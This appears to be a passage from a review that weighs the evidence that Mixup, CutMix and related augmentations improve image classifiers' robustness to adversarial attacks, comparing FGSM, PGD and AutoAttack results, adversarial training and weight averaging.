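The CutMix paper meets the first two requirements fairly well. Yun and colleagues stated a limit of 8/255, used one architecture and training length, and gave accuracy on unaltered images. If they attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the choice of images adds an uncertainty of less than half a point, far less than CutMix's gain of 22.8 points. They trained each network once, but two later teams found similar gains on ImageNet. The evidence therefore supports the claim that CutMix makes a ResNet-50 more accurate on ImageNet under FGSM at 8/255.

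Uddin and colleagues tested SaliencyMix against only one attack, FGSM, so their result doesn't support a claim about adversarial attacks in general. It also can't safely be extended to other data, since CutMix made a wide network on CIFAR-100 worse under FGSM. Their claim that SaliencyMix "significantly improves the robustness" of a network therefore goes further than their test allows. They explained the improvement by its attention to whole objects, but didn't test that explanation.

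The FGSM curve that Zhang, Deng and colleagues published for SVHN uses 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. The Mixup network's large lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of images, though another pair of training runs might give a different gap. The curve supports a claim about one ordinary network and one Mixup network under a one-step attack. It can't show that Mixup networks on SVHN resist stronger attacks, and Lamb and colleagues found that these networks did slightly worse than ordinary networks after twenty steps at 8/255.

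In a separate experiment, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that their approximate adversarial loss was close to the loss under actual attacks. This supports one step in the proof of their robustness theorem, but the data were points in a plane. Testing the theorem's relevance to photographs would require strong attacks with very small limits on how much they can change each image.

In their Region Mixup paper, Saha and Garain tested a black-box attack as well as FGSM and averaged the results over three training runs. But they allowed the black-box attack only 100 queries per image, a fiftieth of the number AutoAttack allows, and Carlini and colleagues write that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000. An attack may fail at 100 queries only because it was stopped too early.

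In the CIFAR-10 test, Mixup was about 20 points more accurate than CutMix under the same short attack, far more than the spread between runs. Region Mixup and Mixup differed by less than a point, so neither was clearly better. A limit of 100 queries could be realistic for an online service that blocks users after that many attempts, but an attacker could still make adversarial examples on another network. Because the test didn't include an ordinary network for comparison, it can't show that any of the three methods improves robustness.

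### Matching claims to evidence

Only a mathematical proof about the finished network can rule out every attack within a limit, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only the specific images they examine. Other evidence supports narrower claims:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| FGSM at one limit, one training run per method | These particular networks differ under FGSM at that limit |
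| FGSM at several limits, several training runs | The method helps against one-step attacks on this dataset and architecture |
| Transfer attack from an ordinary network | The method helps against attackers who have only a network of that kind |
| Black-box attack with a fixed number of queries | The method helps against this attack with that many queries |
| PGD with enough steps, random restarts and several losses | The method helps against strong gradient attacks at that limit |
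| AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the method, several training runs | The method probably improves robustness at that limit |
| The same strong attacks at many small limits | The method moves adversarial examples further away by an estimated amount |
| Proof for the finished network and a given image | No adversarial example exists within the stated limit of that image |

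## What mixing adds to adversarial training

Mixup and CutMix are more useful against multi-step attacks when the network also trains on attacked images, though nearly all of the robustness then comes from those images. Mixing can restore much of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training, or it can reduce a form of overfitting and so raise accuracy under AutoAttack by two or three points.

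Mixup can lower accuracy under attack when training includes no attacked images. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies Mixup as a privacy measure to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training data. Under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.0005 (about 0.13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the Mixup networks were 8.7 to 11.8 points less accurate than ordinary ones. The gap was much smaller at a limit of 0.00001, which allows almost no change to the image, so lower ordinary accuracy can explain only part of the gap at 0.0005. This result counts against the small gain that Choi and colleagues found at low limits, although Mixup settings chosen for privacy may not be typical.

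### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb and colleagues call their combination of the two methods interpolated adversarial training. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, apply Mixup and compute the loss on the blends.
2. Return to the unmixed images and attack each one with seven-step PGD.
3. Apply Mixup to the attacked images and their original labels, and compute the loss on these blends.
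4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

Manifold Mixup can take the place of Mixup in steps 1 and 3. Their plain adversarial training follows the same steps without the mixing, which adds little computation. These are the errors, in per cent, at a limit of 8/255:

| Data and network | Test | Adversarial training | With Mixup | With Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | Unaltered images | 12.32 | 6.45 | 6.48 |
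| CIFAR-10, wide residual | PGD, 20 steps | 54.87 | 54.89 | 55.18 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | Unaltered images | 14.12 | 10.12 | 10.30 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 61.00 | 61.62 | 61.80 |
| SVHN, wide residual | Unaltered images | 6.14 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| SVHN, wide residual | PGD, 20 steps | 53.47 | 58.40 | 52.79 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | Unaltered images | 5.27 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
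| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 54.40 | 54.62 | 54.13 |

On the wide CIFAR-10 network, adding Mixup to adversarial training recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on clean images and left the PGD error unchanged. Mixup alone had an error of 99.27% under the same attack, so the robustness must come from training on attacked images.

Mixup still looks more effective in this setting under one-step attacks than under stronger ones. Under FGSM, it cut the wide network's CIFAR-10 error from 41.87% to 33.83%, but this gain disappeared under twenty-step PGD. On SVHN, the wide network did 1.2 points better with Mixup than with adversarial training alone after seven steps, but 4.9 points worse after twenty.

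Lamb and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation limit of 5/255. Mixup's error was 1.1 points lower than that of adversarial training alone after five steps, but 1.7 points higher after 1,000. Manifold Mixup's error stayed slightly lower than that of adversarial training alone throughout.

Mixup's advantage also depends on the perturbation limit. Mixup led by 4.0 points on unaltered images. After twenty PGD steps, it led by 3.5 points at a limit of 1/255 and 3.0 at 2/255, but trailed by 3.8 at 10/255. The lead at small limits is no larger than the lead on unaltered images, so it probably reflects better ordinary accuracy rather than greater resistance to attack.

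Severe gradient masking is unlikely, because at 5/255 the Mixup network misclassified 25.0% of the adversarial examples made with the ordinary adversarially trained network and 45.0% of those made with its own gradients. But none of these tests used AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, so Mixup could reduce robustness somewhat more than the table shows.

Blending weakens each perturbation, so it isn't obvious that attacked images should still be useful afterwards. Lamb and colleagues extended the Mixup robustness theorem to this case. They proved that the mixing loss on attacked images is approximately at least as high as the loss when a further small perturbation is added to the original attack. The radius of this perturbation has the same form as in the theorem for Mixup alone. The proof requires the network to classify every attacked training image correctly.

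They also proposed that mixing recovers ordinary accuracy by removing excess detail that adversarial training makes a network's internal features keep. To test this, they froze each network's features and trained a small second network to fit random labels on 10,000 examples. It fitted 92.1% of them with features from standard training, 97.0% with features from adversarial training and 71.0% when adversarial training included Manifold Mixup. This order fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that losing detail causes the better accuracy.

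### Robust overfitting

Mixing can also raise robust accuracy by countering robust overfitting, which standard training mostly lacks. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images late in adversarial training but starts to fall on test images. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the problem is more severe at large perturbation limits than at 2/255.

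In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues saw robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 soon after the learning rate dropped, two thirds of the way through training. It disappeared when they added 500,000 images from another dataset.

The standard remedy for the late decline in robust accuracy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. Three earlier studies had found that augmentation beyond random cropping did not improve on early stopping. Mixup slowed or prevented the decline but didn't raise the peak, so it didn't help researchers who stopped early.

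Rebuffi and colleagues got a different result by averaging the network's weights over training. After each update, the program also adjusts a second set of weights, θ′:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The tests then use the averaged weights θ′ instead of the latest weights θ. With τ = 0.999, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 1,000 updates, or roughly ten of the 400 epochs in these experiments. Averaging alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting, because overfitted weights gradually replace the earlier, better ones in the average. With CutMix, however, robust accuracy stays level late in training, so the average still includes good weights and keeps improving.

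The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a limit of 8/255, all with weight averaging. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, with five restarts each, followed by MultiTargeted, another multi-step attack.

| Network | Unaltered, cropping | Unaltered, CutMix | Robust, cropping | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
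| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

CutMix raised every network's robust accuracy by 1.8 to 3.1 points. It improved accuracy on unaltered images for the wide networks but lowered it for the two smaller ones, which may lack the capacity to fit images that are both patched and attacked.

Under AutoAttack, the largest network reached 60.07% accuracy, compared with 57.20% for the earlier network that Rebuffi and colleagues built on. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 32.43% and 30.03%. These comparisons use published networks, but retraining the older recipe gave similar gaps under the attacks in the table. CutMix also added 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet and 0.5 on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues expected little from SVHN because its pictures often contain several digits, so a pasted patch is a poor match for its label.

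Random cropping reduces robust overfitting more than adding CutMix to it does. Without weight averaging, the Wide ResNet-28-10 had 42.27% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.66% with random cropping. With weight averaging, it had 49.74% with no augmentation and 54.44% with random cropping, and adding CutMix raised the latter to 57.50%.

### Averaging as a form of ensemble

Weight averaging probably helps because it imitates an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots of one network from late in training, each with a robust accuracy of about 53%. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that the other two didn't. Pooling the snapshots' predictions can correct many of these errors. Averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their predictions if the network's output changes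 linearly with its weights, which is nearly true of adversarially trained networks.

Two separately trained CutMix networks, pooled together, reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one alone. The same pooling added only 1.25 points for networks trained with cropping, so CutMix seems to make networks differ more in their mistakes.

The best averaging period supports the same account. With cropping alone, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 updates. Longer averages included too many snapshots of declining quality. With CutMix, accuracy kept rising up to τ = 0.999, the longest average tested.

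Mixup improved on cropping by only 0.91 points, less than CutMix did. It worked best with light blending, at α = 0.2, and larger values led to underfitting. CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide on 32-by-32-pixel images, so heavy alteration isn't harmful in itself. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that adversarial training needs intact local detail, which blending destroys but patching preserves. They found that inverting colours or reducing the number of colour levels also lowered robustness, which supports this explanation.

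### Mixing and extra training images

If CutMix works mainly by reducing overfitting, it should add less when the training set is larger. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), supports this. CutMix alone gave 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 63.58%. Using both gave 64.20%, so CutMix added about 0.6 points with the generated images, compared with 2.9 points without them.

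*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports even less benefit. When training used generated images, CutMix and several other augmentation methods beat ordinary augmentation by at most a small margin under 40-step PGD or AutoAttack. The paper notes the conflict with earlier findings and suggests that the benefit may depend on implementation. The generated images probably explain part of the disagreement, because they leave less overfitting for CutMix to prevent.

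### Newer combinations

Later work has moved away from blending images of different classes. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, make two augmented versions of the same image, attack both and blend the results. They train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions. They also weaken the attack on training images near the decision boundary. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

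| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 50.34% | 46.74% |
| *Robust Alignment* method | 83.69% | 53.50% | 47.94% |

The gain was 3.2 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack, so even 100 steps of PGD overstated the gain. Under AutoAttack, the method led the best of the four baselines, which reached 47.72%, by 0.2 points, less than the spread between runs. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their method to a stronger recipe with weight averaging, AutoAttack accuracy on a PreAct ResNet-18 rose from 50.72% to 51.65%. Both comparisons test the blending together with the weaker attacks near the boundary, so neither isolates the effect of blending.

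*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) uses the other half of the 2021 recipe, interpolating the network's weights during training instead of the images. A ResNet-18 reached 26.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, 1.96 points above the best of four other methods. Its robust accuracy hardly fell by the end of training, so robust overfitting can be reduced without mixing images.

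Other researchers combine many simple augmentations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tests the operations of RandAugment one at a time, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only contrast changes improved accuracy under 20-step PGD on their own. Choosing at random among all the operations also helped, even though some were harmful alone, which the paper attributes to variety. However, *AROID* (2023) notes that if the altered images are too hard for the network to fit, accuracy and robustness can both fall even as overfitting shrinks. This matches Mixup's poor results at large α.

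The largest claim for combined augmentation is based on tests with weak attacks. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a separate network once to generate perturbations, then add these to the training images, which avoids repeatedly attacking the classifier as it learns. Combined with random erasing, soft labels and AugMix (which blends several distorted copies of one image), these perturbations gave a wide CIFAR-10 network 92.29% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.83% under PGD.

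The study didn't use AutoAttack, and its figures cast doubt on its PGD test. Its adversarially trained network scored 48.95% under one-step FGSM but 68.00% under ten-step PGD, although ten steps should do more damage than one. A network trained with random erasing and AugMix, but without adversarial examples, still scored 33.58% under PGD, whereas ordinary networks classified almost nothing correctly under PGD in tests by Lamb and colleagues.

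The same experiments suggest that soft labels are one source of Mixup's FGSM gain under standard training. Mixup's accuracy under FGSM was 21.14% with soft labels and 3.91% without them, slightly below the ordinary network's 4.60%. Soft labels also raised RandAugment's FGSM accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48%. Because PGD has previously overestimated the robustness of models trained with strong label smoothing, these gains need testing with AutoAttack before they are counted as robustness.

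*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) does use AutoAttack, in a benchmark that combines many adversarial training methods with four kinds of augmentation: basic augmentation, Cutout, AutoAugment and AugMix. Adding Mixup and CutMix to such a benchmark, with and without weight averaging, would show whether the gains from 2021 hold with newer forms of adversarial training.
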